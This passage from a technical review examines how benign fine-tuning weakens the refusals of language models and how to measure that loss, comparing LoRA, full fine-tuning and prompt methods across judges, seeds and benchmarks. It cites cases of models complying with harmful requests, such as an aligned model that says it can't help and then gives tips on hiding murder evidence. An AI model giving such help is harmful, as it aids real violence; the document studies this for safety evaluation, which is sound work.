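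None of these measures of direction yet gives developers an easy way to detect weakened refusals. Wang and colleagues' method requires a copy of the model trained on unsafe answers, and Joshi and colleagues regard finding a warning sign based on training statistics alone as an open problem. The frozen probe of Cao and colleagues comes closest. It ranks the fine-tuned versions of one model by lost refusals without generating any answers, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. However, it requires a set of harmful requests, and its readings are not comparable between models. Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 at the last template token in runs that raised harmful compliance by 11 to 20 points, while five Gemma runs with rises of at most 8 points retained only 0.42 to 0.50.

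## Measuring safety before and after fine-tuning

A developer still has to test a fine-tuned model by giving it harmful requests and scoring its answers, because no internal signal is reliable enough yet. The result depends on the requests, the scoring rule, the random seed and how the model samples its answers. Any of these can shift the score by several points, and some by more than twenty.

### What to measure, starting with the aligned model

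Aligned models differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests before fine-tuning. In the 138-model study by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B began at 0.7% harmful compliance and Ministral-8B at 24%. A rate of 25% after fine-tuning would be almost no change for Ministral but a large loss of refusals for Llama. Every safety test run on a fine-tuned model should therefore also be run on the aligned model it came from.

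Safety evaluations need to measure refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful compliance, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful compliance alone. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. When they added five copies of 47 of the model's own refusals to the data, a safety classifier flagged about 3% of its English answers to harmful requests, down from 6.9%. But the model also refused 13% to 15% of harmless questions worded to look harmful, up from 9.6%. When fine-tuned without the added refusals, it refused only 6% to 7% of them.

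Task accuracy shows whether fine-tuning taught the model anything. Evaluations also need to check coherence, because a damaged model can look safe. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on harmless data in nine languages. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning in almost every language. It also complied with fewer ordinary instructions, so the researchers suspect that it had partly collapsed rather than become safer.

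### Scoring rules and their errors

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, count an answer as fulfilling a harmful request if it gives substantial content that directly helps with it. An apology at the start doesn't make such an answer safe, and a cheerful "Sure" with nothing useful after it doesn't count as fulfilment. They collected more than 7,000 human judgements by this definition and compared automatic scoring rules with them, using Cohen's kappa:

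$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the rule and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most answers in such tests may be refusals. If people count 80% of answers as refusals, a rule that labels a random 80% as refusals will agree with them 68% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Keyword matching had a kappa of 0.37, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, had one of 0.41. Small language models trained on the human labels scored above 0.80.

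Keyword matching counts a lecture that lacks a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, and an apology followed by real help as safe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked the aligned Llama-3.1-8B how to destroy the evidence of a murder, it began "I can't fulfill that request" and then gave tips on cleaning up without raising suspicion. Fine-tuning also changes a model's phrasing, so a model that has learned to decline in new words will look as if it no longer refuses.

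Llama Guard 2 is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually against a fixed list of hazards. Its low kappa probably reflects both mistakes and a difference in definition, since an answer can comply with a request without containing anything on the hazard list. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that guard models can also misjudge answers that combine a refusal with unsafe help.

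The third option is a general language model with written instructions for judging. It handles unusual answers more flexibly, but its verdicts depend on how the developer words the instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score them under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing the judge's role or procedure moved this rate by up to 20.1 points.

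Most of this instability came from requests about copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. A test set without copyright requests should therefore be much less sensitive to wording. However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

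Zhang also compared judge models, but the comparison doesn't show that GLM-5 is stricter than Claude Sonnet. GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet, but it used only the four wordings that generally produced the highest rates with Sonnet. Sonnet averaged about 17% on those four, so the wording accounts for the gap.

A second judge is an easy way to check the first. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on whether an answer complied for 98.7% of answers after LoRA, but only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which made the answers less fluent. Lower agreement does not always change the conclusion. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three extra judges agreed with the main one on 85% to 91% of answers to harmful requests, but the tested method's harmful compliance rate was between 2.0% and 2.8% with all four. Agreement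 between judges is still weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two language models can make the same mistake.

### Errors that change with fine-tuning

A judge that makes the same mistakes before and after fine-tuning can still measure the change in a model's safety fairly well. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 5.2% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmful requests before plain LoRA fine-tuning on 1,800 harmless examples, and 17.9% after. In English, the rate rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which is within sampling error.

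Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read a sample of answers from one of the runs, without knowing which model had written each one. The guard had measured a rise of 14.1 points in that run, while the readers' marks implied rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's safety, but only by about 40% to 75% as much as the guard had measured.

The guard also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless questions, by 5.5 points, which suggests that the new style of answering triggered some of the flags. Subtracting those 5.5 points from the average rise across all seeds leaves 7.2 points, close to what the readers found. The subtraction is rough because the harmless questions were written to look harmful, a model that refuses less gives the guard more answers to flag, and no one read those answers.

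Human readers also make errors, so one person's reading is not a reliable standard. One of the researchers read answers without knowing their source and did not detect a clear rise in unsafe answers for Tiny Aya. For a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, this reader marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after. The guard flagged 31 of the same answers before and 66 after. Three outside readers each saw part of this set, and two of them detected a rise.

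An English-only test would have missed the Korean result and some of the changes that Hawkins and colleagues found. After fine-tuning on Portuguese data, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. When tested in English, the versions of this model fine-tuned in other languages generally complied less than the aligned model.

### Incoherent answers and conflicting benchmarks

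Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, examined these measurement problems in ordinary fine-tuning. They started from four chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned each one on five datasets:

- Alpaca, the general instruction set
- GSM8K, the school maths problems
- Science10k, 10,000 science questions with worked reasoning
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with a single letter
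- BoolQ, reading questions that it answers with "True" or "False"

The experiments used four LoRA settings for each pair of model and dataset, combining rank 16 or 64 with adapters on two attention matrices or on all linear layers. Every run lasted five epochs with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The model was tested after each epoch, giving 400 fine-tuned checkpoints in total.

They combined 1,840 harmful requests from four sources:

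| Source | Requests | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | 14 risk categories |
| BeaverTails-Intent | 500 | requests that GPT-4o classified as clearly harmful in intent |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | ten for each of 44 categories, including unqualified advice |
| XSTest | 200 | the unsafe half of a test for over-refusal |

Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers report its results as the harmfulness rate. For the models trained on Alpaca, they compared this with the compliance rate from the SORRY-Bench judge, one of the small models that Xie and colleagues had trained on human labels. They also measured coherence by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

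$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and the older model GPT-2 supplies the probabilities.

The harmfulness rates of the Qwen models fluctuated widely after training on ARC and BoolQ. The researchers read the answers and found that models trained to give a letter or a single word often answered safety questions the same way. After training on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B answered a request about destroying evidence with "FALSE", which Llama Guard labelled unsafe. Llama Guard also labelled many of Qwen3-4B's single-letter answers unsafe. Across the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, average harmfulness rose with perplexity, so incoherence could be mistaken for a loss of safety.

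A single-letter answer gives no harmful help, so it should not count as harmful compliance. It is also weak evidence about whether the safety training survived, because the answer format may be hiding what the model would otherwise write. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the new task, which would also better match how people will use the model. They recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity can mislead, however, because a fluent answer to the wrong question can have a low perplexity and a very short but sensible answer can have a high one.

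The two evaluators gave different results even on Alpaca, where single-letter answers were not a problem. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something that the guard classifies as safe. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall, so the two scores would have led a developer to opposite conclusions about when to stop training.

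The choice of benchmark could also reverse a result. After five epochs on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness rate well below the aligned model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Both measurements used the same guard and the same fine-tuned models. One possible reason is that SORRY-Bench includes many borderline requests, such as those for legal or medical advice, while BeaverTails-Intent contains only clearly harmful ones. Fine-tuning could make a model more cautious with borderline requests and less cautious with clearly harmful ones, and a pooled average would hide this.

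Such disagreements make published results hard to combine. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) examined 24 methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

### Seeds and sampling temperature

Scores also vary when the benchmark and judge stay fixed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized sets from Alpaca and Dolly. They trained each combination with five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They tested every checkpoint on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and at 0.7, where it sometimes picks others.

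Fine-tuning clearly raised harmful compliance in every combination, but the size of each increase was uncertain. Two Llama training runs of four epochs on Dolly, identical except for the seed, produced harmful compliance rates of 73% and 82% at temperature 0.7, a difference of about 40 requests.

For the fine-tuned Llama models, temperature 0.7 always gave a higher average rate than temperature 0. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for Mistral.

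One fine-tuned model can also give contradictory answers to the same request. A Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly was asked to insult Asian students at temperature 0.7, and it scolded the user in one attempt and produced xenophobic abuse in another. When Fraser and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times on the same model, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for aligned ones.

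Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't show how harmful an answer is. The team asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a mother-in-law over her politics. Mistral supplied a list, while Llama only predicted that the economy would be a disaster. The judge counted both as compliance, but a separate toxicity classifier scored Mistral's answer 0.90 and Llama's 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A safety test of a model fine-tuned through a company's online service measures the combined effect of the training and any safeguards the company adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after training on the same harmless data. The service logged a check against OpenAI's usage policies, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company adds its own safeguards.

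The 138-model study shows how much the seed matters for larger models. Among the 40 combinations of model and dataset trained with LoRA, the rate of harmful compliance varied across the three seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by up to 26. The largest gap was for Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca, which had rates of 13.2%, 35.8% and 10.1%. With full fine-tuning, the range was wider still for Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly, from 53.5% to 84.4%. These models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences.

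### When is a difference large enough to trust?

Suppose a developer tests two learning rates with 288 harmful requests each, and gets harmful compliance of 20% and 24%. If the true rate is $p$ and the number of requests is $n$, the sampling error of one measurement is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{288}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. The error of a difference between two such measurements is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, about 3.3 points. Two equally safe models would show a gap of 4 points or more in nearly a quarter of such comparisons, so a 4-point difference between two single runs shows little.

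Testing both models on the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard for every model. McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the two models differ. A gap of 4 points is about 12 requests. If one model alone complied with 26 requests and the other alone with 14, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the counts were 16 and 4, it would arise about 1% of the time. The overall rates could be the same in both cases, so developers should keep each model's result for every request.

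Even a clear result in this test applies only to the two models tested. It doesn't establish that one learning rate is safer, because new seeds would produce different models. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, Cao and colleagues measured rates of 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2% with three seeds. The standard deviation of these rates is about 12 points, four times the sampling error from 288 requests. With that much variation, a 10-point difference between two settings would reach two standard errors only with about a dozen seeds for each, and more test requests would hardly help. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, though, and many other combinations vary much less.

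### A measurement protocol

A developer comparing fine-tuning settings can guard against most of these errors with the following steps:

1. Test the aligned model and every fine-tuned version on the same requests, with the same system prompt, judge instructions and sampling settings. Use the temperature that users will get, and repeat the test if it is above zero.
2. Train each setting with at least three seeds and report every result, not only the average. If this costs too much, compare fewer settings.
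3. Use two benchmarks, one with a broad range of requests and one with clearly harmful ones, and report them separately. Test every language in which people will use the model.
4. Score the answers with two judges from different developers. If they disagree about which setting is safer, treat the question as open.
5. Put harmless look-alike questions to each model and run the same judges on the answers. This measures over-refusal and also shows whether a judge has started flagging harmless answers more often.
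6. Measure task accuracy and perplexity, and count incoherent answers separately from refusals and compliance. If the new task has a fixed answer format, add safety questions in that format.
7. Have at least two people read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Include the requests on which the judge's verdict changed after fine-tuning, plus a random selection of the rest. In the Korean study, almost all of the rise that one reader found came from the 53 requests where the guard's verdict had changed.

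A developer with access to the model's weights can add the frozen probe as a check that doesn't depend on a judge to assess the answers.

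## Full fine-tuning, LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods

In experiments on text models, LoRA weakened refusals less than full fine-tuning did, as might be expected given that it usually trains less than 1% as many parameters. An earlier experiment on vision-language models had the opposite result. Most of these comparisons also changed other things, such as the learning rate and the set of trained layers, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from LoRA itself.

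### LoRA and full fine-tuning on text models

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three instruction-style datasets, using LoRA and full fine-tuning separately. Before fine-tuning, Llama complied with 0.7% of harmful requests and Qwen with 3.1%. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates across three seeds after fine-tuning.

| Model | Dataset | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
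|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 34–59% | 74–83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 34–58% | 54–84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code-Alpaca | 36–43% | 77–80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 25–26% | 44–53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 25–32% | 41–50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Code-Alpaca | 23–34% | 55–71% |

Averaged over seeds, compliance was 18 to 40 points higher after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, depending on the row. The two methods' ranges across seeds overlap only for Llama trained on Dolly, and they don't overlap there under the second judge's labels. Differences between seeds can't account for a gap this large and consistent.

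LoRA was still far from safe. Training Llama's rank-16 adapters raised its compliance with harmful requests to as much as 59%, although they contain only about 13.6 million parameters, one for every 590 weights in the model. Cao and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning only on datasets that tend to weaken refusals. LoRA training on school maths and medical questions left both models' refusals in place, but they did not repeat those runs with full fine-tuning.

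Full fine-tuning also changed the models' internal states more. Cao and colleagues measured how far the hidden state at the end of a request moved, relative to the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request. In Llama, it moved by 0.56 to 0.74 under LoRA and by 1.02 to 1.50 under full fine-tuning. In Qwen, it moved by 0.45 to 0.53 under LoRA and by 0.72 to 0.94 under full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage may therefore come from changing the model less, in which case full fine-tuning that changed the model as little could do just as well.

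The results of Kim and colleagues fit that reading. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA, with default full fine-tuning, and with full fine-tuning at carefully chosen settings:

| Test | Full, default | Full, tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success | 15.96% | 4.62% | 3.72% |
| SafetyInstruct, attack success | 8.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 57.5% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
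| WildJailbreak, score on harmless prompts | 80.5 | 74.8 | 73.3 |
| TruthfulQA, factual accuracy | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.8 |

LoRA's attack success rate on AdvBench was three quarters lower than that of default full fine-tuning, but less than one percentage point lower than that of tuned full fine-tuning. The smaller difference amounts to about five of the 520 requests, which is well within sampling error. Tuning the full fine-tuning run therefore closed most of its gap with LoRA.

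LoRA and tuned full fine-tuning both had lower attack success, but they also scored lower on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. These prompts are long and complicated, so the lower scores could reflect more refusals, weaker answers or both. Kim and colleagues describe LoRA's usefulness as competitive, but they do not report its score on MT-Bench, the instruction-following test they use as their main measure of usefulness.

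They also explain LoRA's result by its explicit constraint on the size of the updates, which isn't quite right. LoRA limits the rank of the change to each matrix, but it doesn't cap the size of the product $BA$. A high learning rate or a large $\alpha$ can produce a big change of rank 16. If small changes are what protect refusals, LoRA helps only as long as its settings keep the change small.

### A contrary result from vision-language models

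Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that models fine-tuned with LoRA were less safe than fully fine-tuned ones. They studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers connected an image encoder to Vicuna-1.5, a text chat model, and fine-tuned Vicuna further on conversations about images. Zong and colleagues sent harmful requests without images to the original Vicuna and to versions of LLaVA trained with each method, then scored the answers by keyword matching.

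The training data turned out to include some harmful examples. Llama Guard flagged 247, including sexual material, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts. The researchers removed these and retrained the models.

| Model size | Training data | AdvBench, full | AdvBench, LoRA | XSTest, full | XSTest, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | original | 6.5% | 10.6% | 26.5% | 31.0% |
| 7 billion | cleaned | 5.8% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 21.5% |
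| 13 billion | original | 2.1% | 4.4% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| 13 billion | cleaned | 1.7% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The percentages are attack success rates, and the XSTest columns include only that test's unsafe requests. The smaller Vicuna model started at 3.3% on AdvBench and 9.5% on XSTest, and the larger one at 0.4% and 5.5%.

With the original data, LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning in all four comparisons. After the cleaning, the two methods were about equally safe in three, but LoRA was still four points worse (eight requests out of 200) on XSTest with the larger model. Zong and colleagues conjecture that LoRA learns more effectively than full fine-tuning from a small number of examples, so it also learns more from a few bad ones.

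This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. The gaps before cleaning are only 2 to 5 points, with one model per setting, and changing the seed alone can shift a result by that much. Still, the results agree across both sizes and both tests, which gives the guess some support. A developer who uses LoRA on data of uncertain quality therefore has at least a weak reason to filter the data first.

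Only the rows with cleaned data apply to benign fine-tuning, and in those rows no method is clearly better at preserving safety. They also show that LoRA doesn't prevent the loss of safety training, since the smaller LoRA model still answered more than twice as many of the unsafe XSTest requests as Vicuna had.

### What differs besides the method

Cao and colleagues trained LoRA with ten times the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that LoRA changed the model more, because the two rates apply to different parameters. In full fine-tuning the rate applies directly to the entries of a weight matrix $W$, whereas in LoRA it applies to the entries of $A$ and $B$, and $W$ changes only through their product.

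A rough calculation shows what this means for the first update. $B$ starts at zero, and Adam moves each of its entries by about the learning rate $\eta$. Each entry of the product then adds up $r$ terms of mixed sign, which grow in total like $\sqrt r$. With $\sigma_A$ for the typical size of an entry in $A$, the change to one entry of $W$ is about

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\eta\,\sigma_A\sqrt{r}$$

In the usual implementation, $\sigma_A$ is about 0.009 for a matrix with 4,096 inputs. With $\alpha = 32$, $r = 16$ and $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-4}$, the result is about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA, against $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. The two methods therefore initially change an adapted matrix at similar rates. The rates can diverge later, because $A$ and $B$ both grow and their product grows faster than either.

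A bigger difference is which matrices each method changed. Full fine-tuning changed all of them, while the LoRA runs adapted only the attention matrices, which hold about one sixth of Llama-3.1-8B's weights. LoRA left the feed-forward layers unchanged. These layers transform the information at each position separately and hold about 70% of the weights. The lower compliance after LoRA could come from the low rank, the unchanged feed-forward layers, or both.

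None of these comparisons controls for how well the models learned the new task. Cao and colleagues report no task scores. Zong and colleagues found similar helpfulness for both methods (49.0 for full fine-tuning and 46.8 for LoRA in the smaller model, 54.0 and 53.6 in the larger), but they measured it with text benchmarks, which test old abilities rather than the new skill of discussing images. The LoRA models could therefore have refused better because they learned less about images or about writing code.

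Choosing a learning rate separately for each method can be enough to change the result of a comparison between them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares methods on a different problem, training an encoder (a model that reads text but doesn't write it) to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With 15 seeds per method, full fine-tuning initially led by about two points, and the test for equivalence was inconclusive. After the researchers used validation data to select a rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which counted as equivalent even with a one-point margin. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds also fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. The experiment measured classification accuracy, not refusals, but choosing rates this way could easily change comparisons of harmful compliance too.

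A fair comparison would start both methods from the same aligned model and teach it a task it does badly, using the same examples in the same chat format. Researchers would tune each method's learning rate on held-out examples of that task, save checkpoints throughout every run, and plot compliance with harmful requests against task accuracy.

The plot matters because comparing only the final checkpoints can be misleading. Suppose LoRA finishes at 70% accuracy with 10% harmful compliance, and full fine-tuning finishes at 75% with 40%. LoRA looks much safer, but if full fine-tuning also had 10% harmful compliance when it reached 70% accuracy, the two methods would be equally safe at that accuracy. Cao and colleagues saved intermediate checkpoints for LoRA but not for full fine-tuning, so their data can't show whether LoRA is safer at equal accuracy.

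Two further runs would separate the effect of LoRA's low rank from the effect of which matrices are trained. One would fully fine-tune only the attention matrices, and the other would put LoRA adapters on every linear layer. If fully fine-tuning the attention matrices preserved refusals as well as attention-only LoRA does, low rank would not be the reason they survive. Each run would need several seeds.

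### IA3, prompt-tuning and P-tuning

LoRA is by far the most common parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected the configuration files of 49,982 published adapters from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and 48,007 used LoRA. Three less common methods train even fewer parameters than LoRA.

IA3 learns vectors that rescale some of a model's internal signals. In each layer it multiplies the keys $k$ and values $v$, which the attention mechanism uses to look up and pass on information, and the signals $h$ inside the feed-forward block:

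$$k' = \ell_k \odot k, \qquad v' = \ell_v \odot v, \qquad h' = \ell_h \odot h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The learned vectors $\ell$ start with every entry equal to 1, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For Llama-3-8B they contain about 524,000 numbers in total, compared with about 1.7 million for a small LoRA with rank 4 on two attention matrices per layer.

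Prompt-tuning leaves everything inside the model alone. It puts a few learned vectors, often called virtual tokens, in front of the user's text:

$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_m,\; e(x_1), \dots, e(x_n)\,]$$

Here $e(x_i)$ is the model's usual vector for the $i$-th token, and training adjusts only $p_1, \dots, p_m$. These trained vectors can take any values, unlike the vectors of real words. With 20 virtual tokens of 4,096 numbers each, the method trains 81,920 numbers. P-tuning also learns virtual tokens, but usually by training a small network that produces them.

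Taraghi and colleagues compared these three methods and LoRA on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained on about 20,800 examples from one of two general conversation datasets, using supervised fine-tuning in most settings and direct preference optimization in some. They produced 264 fine-tuned models and dropped 10 that failed to generate text properly and 19 whose conversational quality had collapsed, leaving 235. They tested safety with the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments and used Llama Guard 2 to label each answer.

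The share of safe answers fell by 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The median change was above zero for LoRA and IA3, but prompt-tuning and P-tuning tended to make the models less safe. P-tuning lowered average safety in all eleven categories of harm and prompt-tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each raised it in six. Results varied most with P-tuning, which had a standard deviation of 10.9 points, compared with 3.1 for IA3.

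The number of trained parameters poorly predicts how well refusals survive fine-tuning. Prompt-tuning can train one-twentieth as many parameters as LoRA, yet it weakened refusals more. Taraghi and colleagues note that the 2023 study also reported that some parameter-efficient methods may weaken safety more than full fine-tuning. Their own experiment can't test this because it has no full fine-tuning runs.

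The prompt methods didn't lose safety in exchange for better learning. When a language model rated answers to held-out prompts from the training datasets, IA3 also scored higher than both prompt methods, and LoRA scored higher than P-tuning. In 96 more models trained on the coding dataset CodeAlpaca with the lower learning rate, LoRA and IA3 again stayed closer to the aligned models' safety than the prompt methods did.

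Taraghi and colleagues suggest that adapters leave the core of the safety training more intact, whereas learned prompts alter the input and may bypass it. A simpler explanation may be how the methods are initialized. LoRA and IA3 initially leave the aligned model's behavior unchanged, but learned prompts usually start from random values, so training begins with 20 meaningless vectors in front of every request. Testing the models with untrained prompts would show how much of the safety loss these vectors cause on their own.

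The comparison is also uneven because every method used a learning rate of either $2 \times 10^{-5}$ or $10^{-3}$, and a rate that is far too low for one method can be too high for another. This may explain some of IA3's stability, since an adapter that barely changes the model will preserve its refusals. In one set of runs at the lower rate, IA3's average scores on a test of almost 16,000 reading questions about social bias did not change to three decimal places.

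### Differences between the aligned models

The model mattered about as much as the fine-tuning method. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave safe answers to 94% of the harmful instructions, Gemma to 92%, Qwen to 84% and Mistral to only 55%. Llama stayed close to its starting level under all four methods. Gemma was the only model whose average safety fell by a statistically significant amount, and it fell in every category of harm. Qwen became slightly safer on average.

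Mistral varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. LoRA and IA3 often made it safer, and P-tuning caused the largest drops in safety in the study. Mistral's documentation describes no safety training and states that the model has no moderation mechanism. When fine-tuning makes it safer, the model is learning caution it never had, perhaps from training answers written by more cautious models. These gains have little to do with retaining safety training, but they are included in the averages for each method and probably make LoRA look better at retaining it than it is.

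Gemma's case is less clear-cut. Its developers also describe no specific safety fine-tuning, but they considered safety when choosing their training data. Before fine-tuning, Gemma refused nearly as reliably as Llama, yet the two models responded quite differently to the same fine-tuning. Gemma's loss is more worrying for a developer because it shows that a good safety score before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model's refusals will last.

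Llama Guard 2 is a questionable judge because it agreed only weakly with human readers on SORRY-Bench. To check it, Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 19,800 of the same answers, all from models trained for five epochs on one dataset at the lower learning rate. GPT-4.1 labeled 15.8% of the answers unsafe after LoRA, 21.1% after IA3, 28.5% after prompt-tuning and 32.5% after P-tuning. The corresponding figures from Llama Guard 2 were 13.8%, 17.8%, 28.8% and 34.1%. The four methods rank in the same order under both judges, although no people read the answers.

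### Rank, alpha and target modules

A developer who has settled on LoRA still has to choose its rank, its scaling constant $\alpha$ and the matrices it adapts. The evidence on how these affect refusals is much thinner than the evidence on methods. Taraghi and colleagues varied the internal settings of each method under the same training conditions as in the GPT-4.1 check:

| Method | Setting | Average change in safe answers |
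|---|---|---|
| LoRA | rank 4 | +4.9 points |
| LoRA | rank 8 | +6.1 points |
| LoRA | rank 16 | +7.1 points |
| IA3 | rescaling queries, values and feed-forward signals | +1.0 point |
| IA3 | rescaling keys, values and feed-forward signals | +0.9 points |
| Prompt-tuning | 20 virtual tokens | −6.3 points |
| Prompt-tuning | 50 virtual tokens | −8.2 points |
| Prompt-tuning | 100 virtual tokens | −13.2 points |
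| P-tuning | 20 virtual tokens | −15.3 points |
| P-tuning | 50 virtual tokens | +2.3 points |
| P-tuning | 100 virtual tokens | +2.6 points |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that these settings change the size of the effects but not the general ranking of methods. The P-tuning results don't fit this conclusion well. With 20 virtual tokens, P-tuning had the worst result in the table, but with 50 it did better than IA3. Some of this improvement may come from lost capability, since accuracy on the bias questions whose answer is stated in the text fell by 18 to 19 points with the longer prompts, and a model that misreads questions can also fail to help with harmful ones. Still, the evidence against P-tuning depends partly on the choice of 20 tokens.

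The LoRA rows are weak evidence for using a higher rank, because the differences between ranks were not statistically significant and the averages include Mistral. The experiment also held $\alpha$ at 16, so the factor $\alpha / r$ in front of $BA$ fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16. By the rough formula above, the size of the first update is proportional to $\alpha / \sqrt r$, which halves between those ranks. The higher-rank models may have been safer because their updates were smaller.

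Keeping $\alpha / r$ constant, which is also common, would create the opposite problem, because the first update would double in size between rank 4 and rank 16. To isolate the effect of rank, a researcher would have to retune the learning rate at every rank and compare the models at equal task accuracy. The same applies to $\alpha$, which acts much like the learning rate when rank is fixed.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) examines rank in more detail, but for the reverse problem of adding refusals to a model that lacks them. The experiments start from three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. These versions are good at mathematics and code but often answer harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained them on harmful requests paired with refusals, saved a checkpoint after every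 epoch, and plotted safety against reasoning ability.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but worse at reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax. LoRA reached similar safety and kept reasoning close to its original level in most tests. Rank 1 was enough, and in the 14-billion-parameter model it gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning of any rank tested when reasoning was measured on competition mathematics, and close to the best on science questions.

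If a rank-1 change can install refusals, then refusals depend on few directions in the weights, and a rank-4 or rank-16 change could plausibly disturb them. Lowering the rank within the usual range is therefore not a reliable way to protect safety training. Some LoRA variants instead restrict which directions the adapter can use.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied where they placed the adapters. Adapting only the feed-forward layers worked about as well as adapting the attention layers too. Within the feed-forward layers, adapting only the up-projection, which expands the signal before the block processes it, gave the best trade-off, while adapting only the down-projection gave a noticeably worse one. Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked better than adapting 16 early or late ones.

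Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test whether a developer could keep refusals by leaving those same parts untrained. The middle layers look like a good candidate, because the internal drift that accompanies lost refusals becomes visible there in most of the models that Cao and colleagues examined. But the layers where refusals are easiest to add may not be the ones where ordinary fine-tuning damages them. The IA3 rows in the table don't help settle this, since swapping queries for keys made almost no difference to safety.

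### When a low-rank update spares old behaviour

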